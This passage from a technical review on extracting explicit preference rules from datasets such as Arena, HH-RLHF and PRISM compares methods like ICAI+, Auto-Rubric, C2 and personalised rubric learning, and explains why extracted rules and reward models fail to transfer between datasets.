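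All these figures are for single rules that people chose by hand, and AlpacaEval is the only one of the three datasets that contributed no pairs to the extraction. Researchers seldom test whole rule sets on a new dataset. Clifford and colleagues, for example, extracted and tested a separate set for each of the same three datasets. Sun and colleagues are an exception. They extracted weighted rules from HelpSteer3 and tested them on RubricBench, and the rules did transfer, but their system selects different rules for each prompt.

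### Datasets that reward opposite things

The datasets conflict most sharply on refusals. Movva and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each dataset, so the features below aren't identical, but they concern whether to refuse.

| Dataset | A response that | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| Arena | avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
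| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |

Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was largest and confirmed that the losing response was usually an appropriate refusal, while the winning response often contained toxic material. To check that the preference for sexual content wasn't just a dislike of refusals, they removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, about 9% of the dataset, and the effect stayed the same.

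In HH-RLHF, annotators reject responses that deflect or plead uncertainty as often as responses that assist with violence. A rule such as "prefer the response that declines" would therefore predict their choices correctly on one part of the dataset and incorrectly on another.

Movva and colleagues chose 12 features general enough to appear in several datasets, so that they could compare the datasets on the same features. They had GPT-5 mini mark which response showed each feature more in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets, then fitted the same length-controlled regression as before. For each feature, they left out any dataset where fewer than 5% of the pairs differed on it.

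In general, preferences split into two groups, with Reddit and Arena in one and HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment in the other. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena and lowered it on HH-RLHF. A critical stance that stresses harms won on Reddit and lost on Community Alignment. Arena's users strongly favoured an informal tone, which PRISM's annotators disliked most of the 12 qualities. The exceptions were direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting, which tended to win on every dataset.

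The datasets split by how people came to label them. The Arena and Reddit labels come from visitors and readers who took part for their own reasons, while the other three datasets come from recruited annotators who followed instructions. The split doesn't show whether the two groups have different tastes or whether the same people would answer differently under different instructions.

### Finding out why a rule fails

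A rule can fail on a new dataset for three reasons, which correspond to the three draws that produce a preference pair.

| Cause | What the votes look like | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| People have different tastes | The rule applies often in both datasets, but its accuracy moves to the other side of 50% | Have people from one dataset label pairs from the other |
| The prompts make the rule irrelevant | Accuracy depends on whether the prompt calls for the quality | Score the rule separately on prompts that do and don't call for it |
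| The responses never differ on the quality | Coverage is close to zero | Write new responses to the same prompts, with and without the quality |

Preference data can't measure preferences about something on which the responses never differ, as PRISM and Community Alignment illustrate. Annotators for both datasets were told to start conversations about values, yet the datasets measure different preferences. PRISM drew its responses from 21 models with a lot of randomness, and they differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment had a single model write four responses reflecting diverse values, and these differ in content, such as luxury against budget travel or optimism against criticism.

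Community Alignment's annotators rarely had the chance to reject a refusal, so a rule about refusals from PRISM would apply to few of their comparisons. The rule's low coverage would not be evidence that these annotators are indifferent to refusals. Checking coverage needs no labels, so a researcher can do it before paying for any. The same model should vote on both datasets, because models often disagree about whether a rule applies.

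Community Alignment's sustainability feature is the clearest case of prompts that are irrelevant to the feature. In one published example, a beginner asks for help building a website from scratch, and the losing response begins with the environmental impact of web hosting. In another, someone asks for outfit ideas for a formal event, and the losing response recommends renting or buying second-hand.

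More than one cause can affect the same rule. The reaction to sustainability also varies with annotators' politics, so differences in taste contribute. To separate the effects, a researcher could collect prompts that ask about the environment, have people choose between responses that do and don't discuss it, and compare their choices across political groups.

The neutrality rule reverses between Arena and PRISM, and the evidence doesn't show whether the prompts, the people or both are responsible. The rule's coverage is adequate on both datasets, so the cause isn't a lack of response pairs that differ in neutrality. PRISM encouraged its annotators to raise contentious subjects, where a neutral answer is often appropriate. Arena's visitors ask for whatever they like, and a neutral answer to a request for a story or a recommendation may be unhelpful.

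Settling this would take a modest amount of labelling. If Arena users and PRISM annotators both judged the same 200 PRISM pairs to which the rule applies, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be just under 10 points, small enough to detect a 17-point reversal. The two groups would also need the same instructions, since HH-RLHF shows that asking people for the less harmful answer changes which answers they choose.

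### Trained reward models fail in the same way

Reward models trained on the same labels learn the same conflicts, and nobody can find them by reading the model. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama 3.2 3B on Arena's choices and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model picks the best of several responses. On the safety questions it was right 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

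They reversed the labels on the 1,000 Arena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature. A model trained on the relabelled data scored 46.2% on the safety questions, and its results on the rest of the benchmark barely changed. The original Arena model therefore failed because it had accurately learned its users' preference, which is the opposite of what the safety questions reward.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested a related weakness, which is whether a reward model changes its verdict when the user wants something different. They built 1,097 test items covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each one:

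1. They took a question from an existing benchmark and had language models write four responses in clearly different styles. The styles varied in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and how tightly the text was organised.
2. A language model wrote four new versions of the question, each describing a situation in which one of the four responses is the best choice.
3. Another step added two rewordings of each version, making 12 prompts per item.

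One item is about the meaning of armed robbery. The right response is terse and formal if the request is for a precise legal definition, and casual and wordy if it is for a safety workshop with teenagers.

Under this design, a model that ignores the prompt and always ranks the four responses in the same order scores no better than chance. Its top choice is right for exactly one of the four versions, so it picks the best response 25% of the time. In head-to-head comparisons, the response it ranks first wins three, the second wins two, the third wins one and the last wins none, which gives six out of 12, or 50%. A flat rule such as "prefer the more concise response" would get the same scores if applied regardless of the prompt.

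Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations of reward models and language models used as judges. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the four kinds of question. Consistency is the share of cases in which a model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a request.

| Model | Picks the best of four | Right in head-to-head comparisons | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
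| Ignores the prompt | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 49.3% | 69.8% | 16.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model | 49.2% | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 46.8% | 67.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 31.1% | 55.4% | 58.8% or lower |

The best result is 49.27%, about a third of the way from the score of a model that ignores the prompt to a perfect score. The last model in the table, which was trained directly on preference pairs without a separate scoring network, did little better than one that ignores the prompt. Size helped less than might be expected, since a reward model with 8 billion parameters did as well as a language model with 235 billion. The largest models in the test date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

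The large language models were also unstable. Qwen3-235B gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a request in only 16.3% of cases, so much of its accuracy depends on how the user phrases the request. Some of this instability comes from the task, because four responses can be ranked in 24 ways and a single swapped pair counts as a change. But by the same measure, the small reward model's rankings stayed the same in 58.0% of cases.

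Most of the reward models did worst on reasoning questions. Zhou and Li had checked that the mathematical answers and the code were correct, so the responses differed only in style. They suggest that a derivation leaves less room for stylistic variation, so the differences are harder to detect. If they are right, this is a mild form of the problem of responses that hardly differ.

Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. Each prompt was written to suit one response, which counts as the correct answer. Two other models reviewed the items, and Zhou and Li inspected a random 20% by hand, but no users expressed these preferences. The benchmark can therefore test whether a model follows a preference that the prompt makes clear, but not whether it predicts differences in taste between people who type the same words, as the Arena users and PRISM groups might.

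A researcher could test extracted rules the same way, by giving an LLM judge a rule set from Arena or PRISM and comparing its score on these items with the default judge's. A lower score would mean the rules were overriding what the user had asked for, which testing on more pairs from the original dataset would probably not reveal.

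## Making extracted rules predict better on unseen judgements

A rule set can predict new choices badly because its rules fitted the old ones by chance, because their wording is vague, or because several of them repeat one idea. It can also fail because one list doesn't suit every prompt or every person. The remedies range from recounting the voting model's existing votes to training a new model on thousands of labelled pairs, so it helps to identify the fault first.

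### Filtering out lucky rules

Filtering, which keeps only the candidate rules that match the labels, can greatly improve accuracy. When Findeis and colleagues tested a judge on AlpacaEval with reversed labels, its default accuracy was 26.9%. Randomly picked rules raised this to 40.8%, and filtered rules raised it to 66.4%. Reversed labels exaggerate the benefit of filtering, because a judge with poor rules falls back on preferences that those labels contradict. The 2.8-point gain from filtering on ordinary labels in *PReMISE* is a more realistic expectation.

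The usual filter scores each rule partly on the pair it came from, which the rule nearly always gets right. Suppose a rule that is no better than chance applies to seven of 65 training pairs, just enough to pass a 10% coverage threshold. If it gets its source pair right, it has an 11% chance of getting at least six of the seven right, an accuracy of 86% or more.

A developer can remove this advantage by proposing rules from one half of the training pairs and scoring them on the other half. This needs no extra model calls, but it leaves fewer pairs for each step. A rule whose true accuracy is 60% has to apply to about 96 pairs before its expected score exceeds the 95% margin around guessing. If the rule has 10% coverage, scoring alone takes about 960 pairs. With fewer pairs, raising the coverage threshold is safer than trusting a high accuracy figure.

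Voting uses nearly all the compute. Clifford and colleagues estimate that one run of the original method takes about 100 model calls to propose rules and 10,000 to vote on them.

### Rewriting vague rules

Filtering can only choose among the rules that the discoverer wrote. ICAI+, the refinement that Clifford and colleagues propose, tests rules while it is still generating them and rewrites the ones that nearly work:

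1. Draw a calibration sample of 100 training pairs.
2. Have the discoverer propose candidate rules in the usual way.
3. Have the voting model apply each candidate to the calibration pairs one after another, keeping a running count of coverage and accuracy.
4. Drop a candidate if its coverage is below 2% after 50 pairs (for some models, below 4% after 20), or if its accuracy is below 55% once it has applied to more than four pairs.
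5. If a candidate's accuracy lies between 55% and 65%, show the discoverer some pairs that the rule got right and some that it got wrong, and ask for a more precise version. The new version goes through the same test.
6. Stop when 50 rules have passed.

The greedy procedure then picks 30 of the 50.

Rewriting mostly adds exceptions. One refined AlpacaEval rule favours concrete details about features, unless the user has asked for something short or simple. Some exceptions don't help, such as the one in a rule that favours accurate, actionable instructions unless correctness is the main concern, in which case it favours accuracy. The voting prompt that Clifford and colleagues publish contains only the two responses and the rules. Unless the response text includes the user's request, the voting model has no information about whether the user asked for brevity.

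The table compares the refined rules with the unrefined ones, averaged over the same 18 combinations of model and dataset as before.

| Executor | Test, unrefined (%) | Test, ICAI+ (%) | Gap, unrefined (points) | Gap, ICAI+ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5 | 65.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 | 8.8 | 5.6 |
| Priority vote | 60.1 | 62.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Boosted trees | 61.3 | 64.6 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
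| Decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 | 5.2 | 4.9 |

In paired comparisons of the published results, the majority vote gained 3.9 points on average (±1.9) with ICAI+ and improved in 16 of the 18 combinations. Both exceptions involved GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest model. The LLM judge gained 1.0 point (±1.2), which could be chance. Nearly all of that gain came from AlpacaEval, and the average change on Arena and PRISM was close to zero. A developer who uses an LLM judge therefore has little reason to expect better labels from ICAI+.

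The individual rules improved more clearly. Averaged over the 18 combinations, the unrefined rules applied to about a sixth of the test pairs and the refined ones to half. Accuracy fell from 71.5% in training to 59.6% on the test for the chosen unrefined rules, but only from 65.9% to 62.4% for the refined ones.

Part of the smaller gap may come from Clifford and colleagues limiting ICAI+ to 50 candidates, against 100 for the original method, to keep the amount of computation similar. The greedy procedure then tries 1,065 lists instead of 2,565 to choose 30 rules, so it has fewer chances to fit noise. But the gain doesn't depend on greedy selection. When they ranked the rules individually instead, the majority vote's accuracy still rose from 62.7% to 65.9% on the test. They also drew equal numbers of rewritten and never-rewritten rules from the final ICAI+ lists, and a majority vote over ten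 rewritten rules was significantly more accurate than one over ten never-rewritten rules. Rewriting therefore seems to improve accuracy beyond what stricter filtering does.

It is less clear what the refined rules measure, because many of them describe a good answer in general, such as one that gives the most correct and complete essential information. A model voting on such a rule has to decide for itself which answer is better. This could explain why the LLM judge and the majority vote agreed on 78.4% of test pairs with the refined rules, up from 73.4%. It could also explain why the majority vote improved most on AlpacaEval, where the labels already resemble the models' own preferences. Different models agreed about as often as before on which answer a rule favours, so the new wording isn't clearly less ambiguous. Running ICAI+ on reversed labels would test whether its rules can still describe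 preferences that the voting model doesn't share.

ICAI+ takes about 2,000 calls to find its rules and 5,000 to vote on them. This total is lower than the original method's only because there are half as many candidates. Finding each surviving rule takes about 40 calls, compared with one in the original method. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper that Clifford and colleagues cite, takes another approach to getting better candidates, refining rules through a structured debate between personas.

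### Removing rules that repeat each other

Ranking rules one at a time tends to produce near-duplicates, since a reworded copy of a good rule also scores well. Greedy selection avoids duplicates by fitting the labels more closely, which causes it to overfit. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Auto-Rubric, a three-stage method from Alibaba and Ant Group that selects for variety without using the labels.

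In the first stage, the language model Qwen3-32B reads a labelled pair and writes rules that explain the choice. A judge then applies those rules to the same pair. If it picks the wrong response, the model revises the rules and tries again, up to ten times. Xie and colleagues call this verification. On HelpSteer3, which people labelled, the first draft led the judge to the recorded choice for 86.1% of pairs, and this rose to 95.8% by the ninth revision. On UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, the figures were 93.9% and 99.2%.

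Verification removes explanations that don't fit their own pair, but it can't detect rules that fit only by luck, because it never tests them on another pair. It may even make the rules worse when a label is wrong, because the loop keeps rewriting the explanation until the judge's choice matches that label. HelpSteer3 needs more revisions than UltraFeedback, which fits this account, since HelpSteer3's human labellers are less consistent than GPT-4, which labelled UltraFeedback.

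The second stage removes duplicates by choosing rules whose embeddings point in different directions. It measures the variety of a set of rules with the coding rate:

$$C(E,\varepsilon)=\tfrac12\log\det\Big(I+\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon^2|R|}E^\top E\Big)$$

Each column of the matrix $E$ is the embedding of one rule, $|R|$ is the number of rules, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The tolerance $\varepsilon$, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how finely the measure distinguishes rules. The determinant grows with the volume that the embeddings span, so similar rules add little to it.

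In a small example with embeddings of length one and natural logarithms, a single rule scores $\tfrac12\log 5 = 0.805$. Adding an exact copy leaves the score at 0.805, while adding an unrelated rule raises it to $\tfrac12\log 9 = 1.099$. Adding a third unrelated rule to that pair raises the score to 1.271, but adding a copy of the first rule instead lowers it to 1.073. The score falls because of the division by $|R|$, which gives the procedure a natural place to stop.

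The procedure takes pairs in batches of ten. After each batch, it pools the new rules with those it has already kept, then rebuilds the list by repeatedly adding the rule that raises the coding rate most. It stops when two batches in a row add almost nothing. On HelpSteer3, it stopped after seven batches (70 pairs) with about 60 rules. The third stage sorts the rules under five headings, such as factual accuracy and clear presentation.

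Xie and colleagues tested each stage by removing it. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks with Qwen3-32B as the judge and rules extracted from HelpSteer3.

| Version | RewardBench 2 (%) | RM-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 75.6 | 85.7 |
| Full method | 82.3 | 88.1 |
| One draft per pair, no revision | 79.8 | 86.1 |
| Revision without checking the label | 82.0 | 85.8 |
| Random choice of rules instead of the coding rate | 79.1 | 86.8 |
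| Flat list instead of headings | 81.1 | 87.4 |

Across five runs of the whole pipeline with different samples of pairs, the standard deviation was 0.35 points on RewardBench 2 and 0.22 on RM-Bench, so most of these differences are larger than the variation between runs. Choosing rules by coding rate adds 3.2 points on one benchmark and 1.3 on the other. Verification helps on RM-Bench, but on RewardBench 2 it adds only 0.3 points over revising the rules blindly. Randomly chosen rules still provide about half of the total gain on each benchmark. The comparison leaves out k-means clustering, which Inverse Constitutional AI uses to remove duplicates and which takes less compute, so it doesn't show whether the coding rate works better.

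The coding rate does not measure accuracy. A useless rule about an unusual topic will score well on variety because no other rule resembles it. The method is therefore best applied to rules that have already passed a filter on separate labelled pairs.

### How much seventy pairs contribute

The test of Auto-Rubric is demanding in one respect, because its rules came from general conversations but were tested on data from four other sources. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and RewardBench 2 has four responses per question. RM-Bench controls for length and formatting, and JudgeBench tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Many of the questions have a right answer, so the results are better evidence of how well the rules identify good answers than of how well they predict what a particular group of people will choose.

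The table gives the average accuracy over the four benchmarks. Every method used the same number of repeated votes.

| Judge | No rules (%) | Inverse Constitutional AI rules (%) | Auto-Rubric rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.84 | 84.45 | 84.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.95 | 85.55 | 84.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.47 | 83.54 | 86.26 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.04 | 89.15 | 89.30 |
| GPT-4o | 75.33 | 76.21 | 79.30 |
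| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.33 | 87.75 | 88.85 |

Xie and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B rules extracted from 70 preference pairs and compared its judgements with those of a reward model that Skywork built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million pairs. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-8B with the rules scored 80.9% and the reward model scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues conclude that the signals in preference data are highly compressible.

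The paper's results suggest that Qwen3-8B already roughly matched the Skywork reward model before it saw any of the 70 pairs, since it averaged 81.84% with no rules and Skywork averaged 81.98%. Auto-Rubric's rules added 2.8 points, and rules from Inverse Constitutional AI, which has neither verification nor a coding rate, added 2.6. Across all six judges, the average gain was 2.8 points for Auto-Rubric, 1.8 for Inverse Constitutional AI, and 1.0 for a general judging prompt written by people for the Arena-Hard benchmark.

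Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker judge, averaged 59.4% without rules and 61.8% with them. A reward model that Skywork built on the same model averaged 90.9%. If the 70 pairs held most of what the larger dataset contains, they should have closed far more of that 31-point gap. Qwen3 probably already contained most of the knowledge that makes the method work with it, and the rules direct its attention to that knowledge.

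The source of the labels also made little difference. Rules from HelpSteer3's human labels and rules from UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels gave averages within 1.5 points of each other for every judge. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness. The averages would also be close if both lists described good writing in general and neither captured anything particular to the people who labelled HelpSteer3. The headings support this explanation, since few people would object to following instructions or getting the facts right. The paper doesn't include the most direct control, which would be a list Qwen3-32B wrote without seeing any preference data.

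With Qwen3-32B, the rules raised accuracy on RewardBench 2's questions about ties from 56.9% to 82.4%, a far larger gain than on any other question type. These questions test how a judge rates single responses, so researchers who study choices between two responses may want to leave them out of the average.

### Writing rules for each prompt

When a rule improves predictions on one kind of prompt and worsens them on another, a developer can train a model to write a new list of rules for each prompt. Lv and colleagues did this for research reports. They collected 5,651 pairs of reports, each judged by at least three of 16 experts, and split them by question into training, validation and test sets (8:1:1).

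Their rule writer sees only the question. It outputs a list of rules, each with a weight $w_k$. A judge, Qwen3-235B, gives a report a mark $v_k$ between 0 and 1 on each rule, and the report's score is the weighted average:

$$S=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The writer was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A list of rules earns +1 if it gives the preferred report the higher score and −1 otherwise. A second reward comes from a language model that grades the list for coherence and coverage, and a list in the wrong format is penalised. The table shows accuracy on the held-out questions for writers of two sizes.

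| How the rule writer learned | Qwen3-14B (%) | Qwen3-30B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 56.1 | 58.5 |
| Imitating rules written by GPT-5 | 59.8 | 59.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, graded by a language model | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarded for matching the experts | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| Both rewards | 65.2 | 65.7 |

With about 570 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of four points. The five methods rank in the same order for both sizes, which makes the ranking more believable than either column alone would. Most of the gain came from the experts' choices. Adding the language model's grades raised accuracy by less than a point, which could be noise.

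The train-test split only measures how well the rules predict judgements on new questions, because the training and test data share the same topics, the same pool of experts and the same workflow for generating reports. A company with different readers would need to test the rules again.

Lv and colleagues also used the trained writer's rules as the reward in training a model to write research reports. That model scored 49.3 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 43.4 when GPT-5 wrote the rules. Language models do the scoring on that benchmark, so the improvement may not carry over to human readers.

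This method needs a lot of data and compute. The experts made about 17,000 judgements, and training the writer took eight GPUs, plus a cluster of 192 more to serve the model that applied the rules. The result is also harder to audit. Each rule exists for only one question, so researchers can't measure its coverage or accuracy and can only test the writer as a whole. There is also no short list of rules that describes what the experts wanted.

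### Rules that mislead the judge

Rule writers may need training, because rules from untrained ones can make a judge less accurate. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested whether an eight-billion-parameter model benefits from rules it writes for itself. They trained two judges, based on Tulu 3 and Qwen3, on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The rule writer saw the prompt and both responses. Averaged over four benchmarks, its rules lowered the Tulu judge's accuracy from 55.0% to 52.8% and raised the Qwen judge's from 74.7% to 75.6%.

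To see why, they had GPT-5 grade the rules on a five-point scale. They chose 300 difficult pairs from RM-Bench for which the model had written at least one good list and one bad one.

| Rules given to the judge | Tulu 3 8B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| A random list | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| A list that GPT-5 graded highly | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| A list that GPT-5 graded poorly | 39.6 | 49.3 |

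Good lists helped about as much as bad ones hurt, and a random list had almost no effect on average. The figures for the good lists are an upper bound on the gain to expect for unseen judgements, because GPT-5 graded lists partly on whether they separated the chosen response from the rejected one, and no one can select lists that way for an unlabelled pair.

C2 uses the labels to train a writer to produce more of the good lists and a judge to recognise the bad ones. For each training pair, let $m_\emptyset$ be the log-probability that the untrained model gives the correct answer without rules, minus the log-probability that it gives the wrong one. This is positive when the model favours the correct answer. Let $m(r)$ be the same quantity when the model is given the list $r$.

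1. Sample 16 lists for the pair and calculate $m(r)$ for each.
2. Call a list helpful if $m(r) > \max(0, m_\emptyset)$ and misleading if $m(r) < \min(0, m_\emptyset)$. If $m_\emptyset = 0.5$, for example, a list with $m(r) = 0.9$ is helpful, one with −0.4 is misleading, and one with 0.3 is neither.
3. Keep the most helpful and the most misleading list. Discard the pair if either kind is missing, which happened for 2% to 7% of pairs.
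4. Train the writer to prefer the helpful list to the misleading one.
5. Train the judge to say whether a list is helpful before it chooses a response, and reward it for getting both right.
6. On a new pair, follow the list if the judge calls it helpful. Otherwise, judge again without it.

On the four benchmarks, C2 averaged 58.3% with Tulu and 78.5% with Qwen, or 3.3 and 3.8 points above the same judges without rules. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens. To test whether this explains the gain, Kawabata and Sugawara let the ordinary judge use as many tokens by taking a majority of repeated verdicts, and C2 still led by about two points on RewardBench.

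Rejecting bad lists of rules helped C2 more than writing better ones. With the Qwen models, replacing C2's judge with the ordinary one lowered its score by 2.3 points on average over three benchmarks, while replacing its trained writer lowered it by 1.5. Leaving the misleading lists out of training lowered it by 2.8. When nine lists in ten were bad, the ordinary Qwen judge fell to 52%, while C2 still scored 70%. The results with Tulu were weaker, and when nine lists in ten were good, C2 did slightly worse than the ordinary judge because it rejected some useful ones.

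Using rules written by a stronger model can be simpler. With rules from Qwen3-32B, the ordinary Tulu judge reached 70.4%, 12 points above C2, and the Qwen judge matched C2. But a model that sees both responses while writing the rules can put its own verdict into them, for instance by asking whether the answer avoids a mistake that only one response makes. The gain may therefore come from the larger model's judgement, and the right baseline is that model choosing between the responses directly.

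C2 is good evidence that a judge should be able to ignore its rules. There is less reason to think C2 would predict the choices of Arena's visitors, because its training labels came from language models and its benchmarks test correctness more than taste.

### Fitting the weights or the rules to one person

If a rule set works for most people but fails for a minority, changing a single weight may be enough to fix it for them. Movva and colleagues tested this on Community Alignment, using the feature on which its annotators differ most, whether a response is in prose or bulleted lists. They fitted a regression to the choices of the less active half of the annotators. Then, for each annotator in the more active half, they adjusted only the weight on that feature, using one to 16 of the person's conversations, and predicted the person's remaining choices.

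The population's weight serves as the starting guess, and the person's own choices pull the estimate away from it. Suppose the average weight on prose is −0.37 with a spread of 0.42 between people, and one person's conversations suggest +0.40 with a standard error of 0.50. Weighting each figure by its precision gives

$$\frac{-0.37/0.42^2 + 0.40/0.50^2}{1/0.42^2 + 1/0.50^2} \approx -0.05$$

so the model would treat this person as nearly indifferent until more choices arrive. This protects against the overfitting that affects rules extracted from nine or twelve choices.

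Adjusting the weight on format for each user with 16 conversations raised the AUC on held-out choices by 1.1%. The gain is statistically significant but small, worth less than one percentage point of accuracy. One reason is that the weight matters only for pairs that differ in format, and only the minority of users who prefer prose gain much. The first few choices gave larger gains when the conversations were those whose responses differed most in format, rather than random ones. Movva and colleagues expect that black-box methods would gain more. They argue for adjusting a single weight because it lets a developer vary format from user to user while keeping political content the same for everyone.

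The experiment is one of the few in this literature to test predictions for people whose data were not used to fit the original model. It used only one dataset, and everyone in the test had made many choices.

Writing a separate list of rules for each person is more ambitious. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, trained a model called PARL to do this from texts that people had written, namely Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines. The model reads a person's earlier texts and proposes rules, and the procedure keeps only those that all the earlier texts satisfy, or nearly all. Reinforcement learning then rewards rules that separate the person's next text from imitations by language models. For a set of imitations $Y$, the central part of the reward is

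$$\Gamma=\prod_{y'\in Y}\sigma\big(\kappa\,(S_{\text{own}}-S_{y'})\big)$$

where $S$ is the average degree to which a text satisfies the rules, $\sigma$ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply it does so. Multiplying the terms means that one convincing imitation is enough to spoil the reward.

The contrast with imitations was essential. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded the model only for writing rules that the person's own text satisfied, every Amazon review passed, and so did nearly all of the imitations.

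Each person's rules were tested on that person's most recent text, which passed only if it satisfied every rule. The table gives the pass rates for the version of PARL that rewards both the contrast and the fit.

| Task | Person's own text (%) | Strongest imitation (%) | Unpersonalised model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93.1 | 90.5 | 27.2 |
| Reddit posts | 84.8 | 77.0 | 21.9 |
| News headlines | 83.2 | 81.4 | 33.1 |

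A predictor that picks whichever of two texts passes, and guesses at random when both or neither do, has an accuracy of 50% plus half the difference between the pass rates. On Amazon reviews, PARL's rules would pick the person's own text over the unpersonalised model's 83% of the time, but over the strongest imitation only 51% of the time. The highest accuracy against the strongest imitation is 54%, on Reddit. A graded score might predict better than pass/fail, but it would have to be much better to be useful.

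Most of these people also had earlier texts in the training data. To test the model on unseen people, Qiu and colleagues took the version trained on reviews of books, films and television and had it write rules for people who reviewed CDs and vinyl records. They report that the rules still separated the reviewers' own texts from the imitations.

Neither test involves choosing between responses. People may write tersely and still want full answers from a chatbot, so rules that identify someone's writing won't necessarily predict which response they will pick. Qiu and colleagues also warn that the method works poorly when a person's history is short, and they assume that tastes don't change over time.

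### Which fault to fix first

A developer should address faults that affect every pair first, because they can be mistaken for other faults. For example, a rule about fresh ingredients that fits by chance can look like a difference between two groups of people. Before changing anything, the developer should score the default judge on the validation pairs. If its score is already near the noise ceiling, better rules can help explain the choices but can't improve predictions much.

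| Order | Sign on the validation pairs | What to try | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The majority vote is far less accurate than in training, and many chosen rules apply to few pairs | Raise the coverage threshold and score rules on pairs that didn't produce them | No new calls, but fewer pairs per step |
| 2 | Rules apply widely but are right only 55% to 65% of the time, or the judge and the majority vote often disagree | Rewrite the rules from counterexamples, as in ICAI+ | About 2,000 calls per run |
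| 3 | Several top rules cast the same votes on most pairs | Select for variety with the coding rate, after filtering | One embedding per rule |
| 4 | A rule is right on one kind of prompt and wrong on another | Add a condition to the rule; if that fails, train a rule writer | From a few calls to thousands of labelled pairs and a GPU cluster |
| 5 | Accuracy differs between people by more than chance allows | Adjust the weights on one or two matters of style | About 16 choices per person |

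The first three steps can be tried in an afternoon, and running each of them five times costs about $100, at roughly $7 per run. A developer who only needs labels and has an LLM judge that beats the majority vote can often skip the second step, since ICAI+ barely changed the judge's accuracy. Someone auditing what annotators rewarded should still do it, because the majority vote is the better measure for that purpose and improved the most.

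A trained rule writer belongs late in the order, both because of its cost and because it gives up the short, readable list of rules. It makes sense only when prediction matters more than explanation. If it is used, the judge should be allowed to ignore its rules, and the comparison should include the strongest model in the pipeline choosing without any rules.
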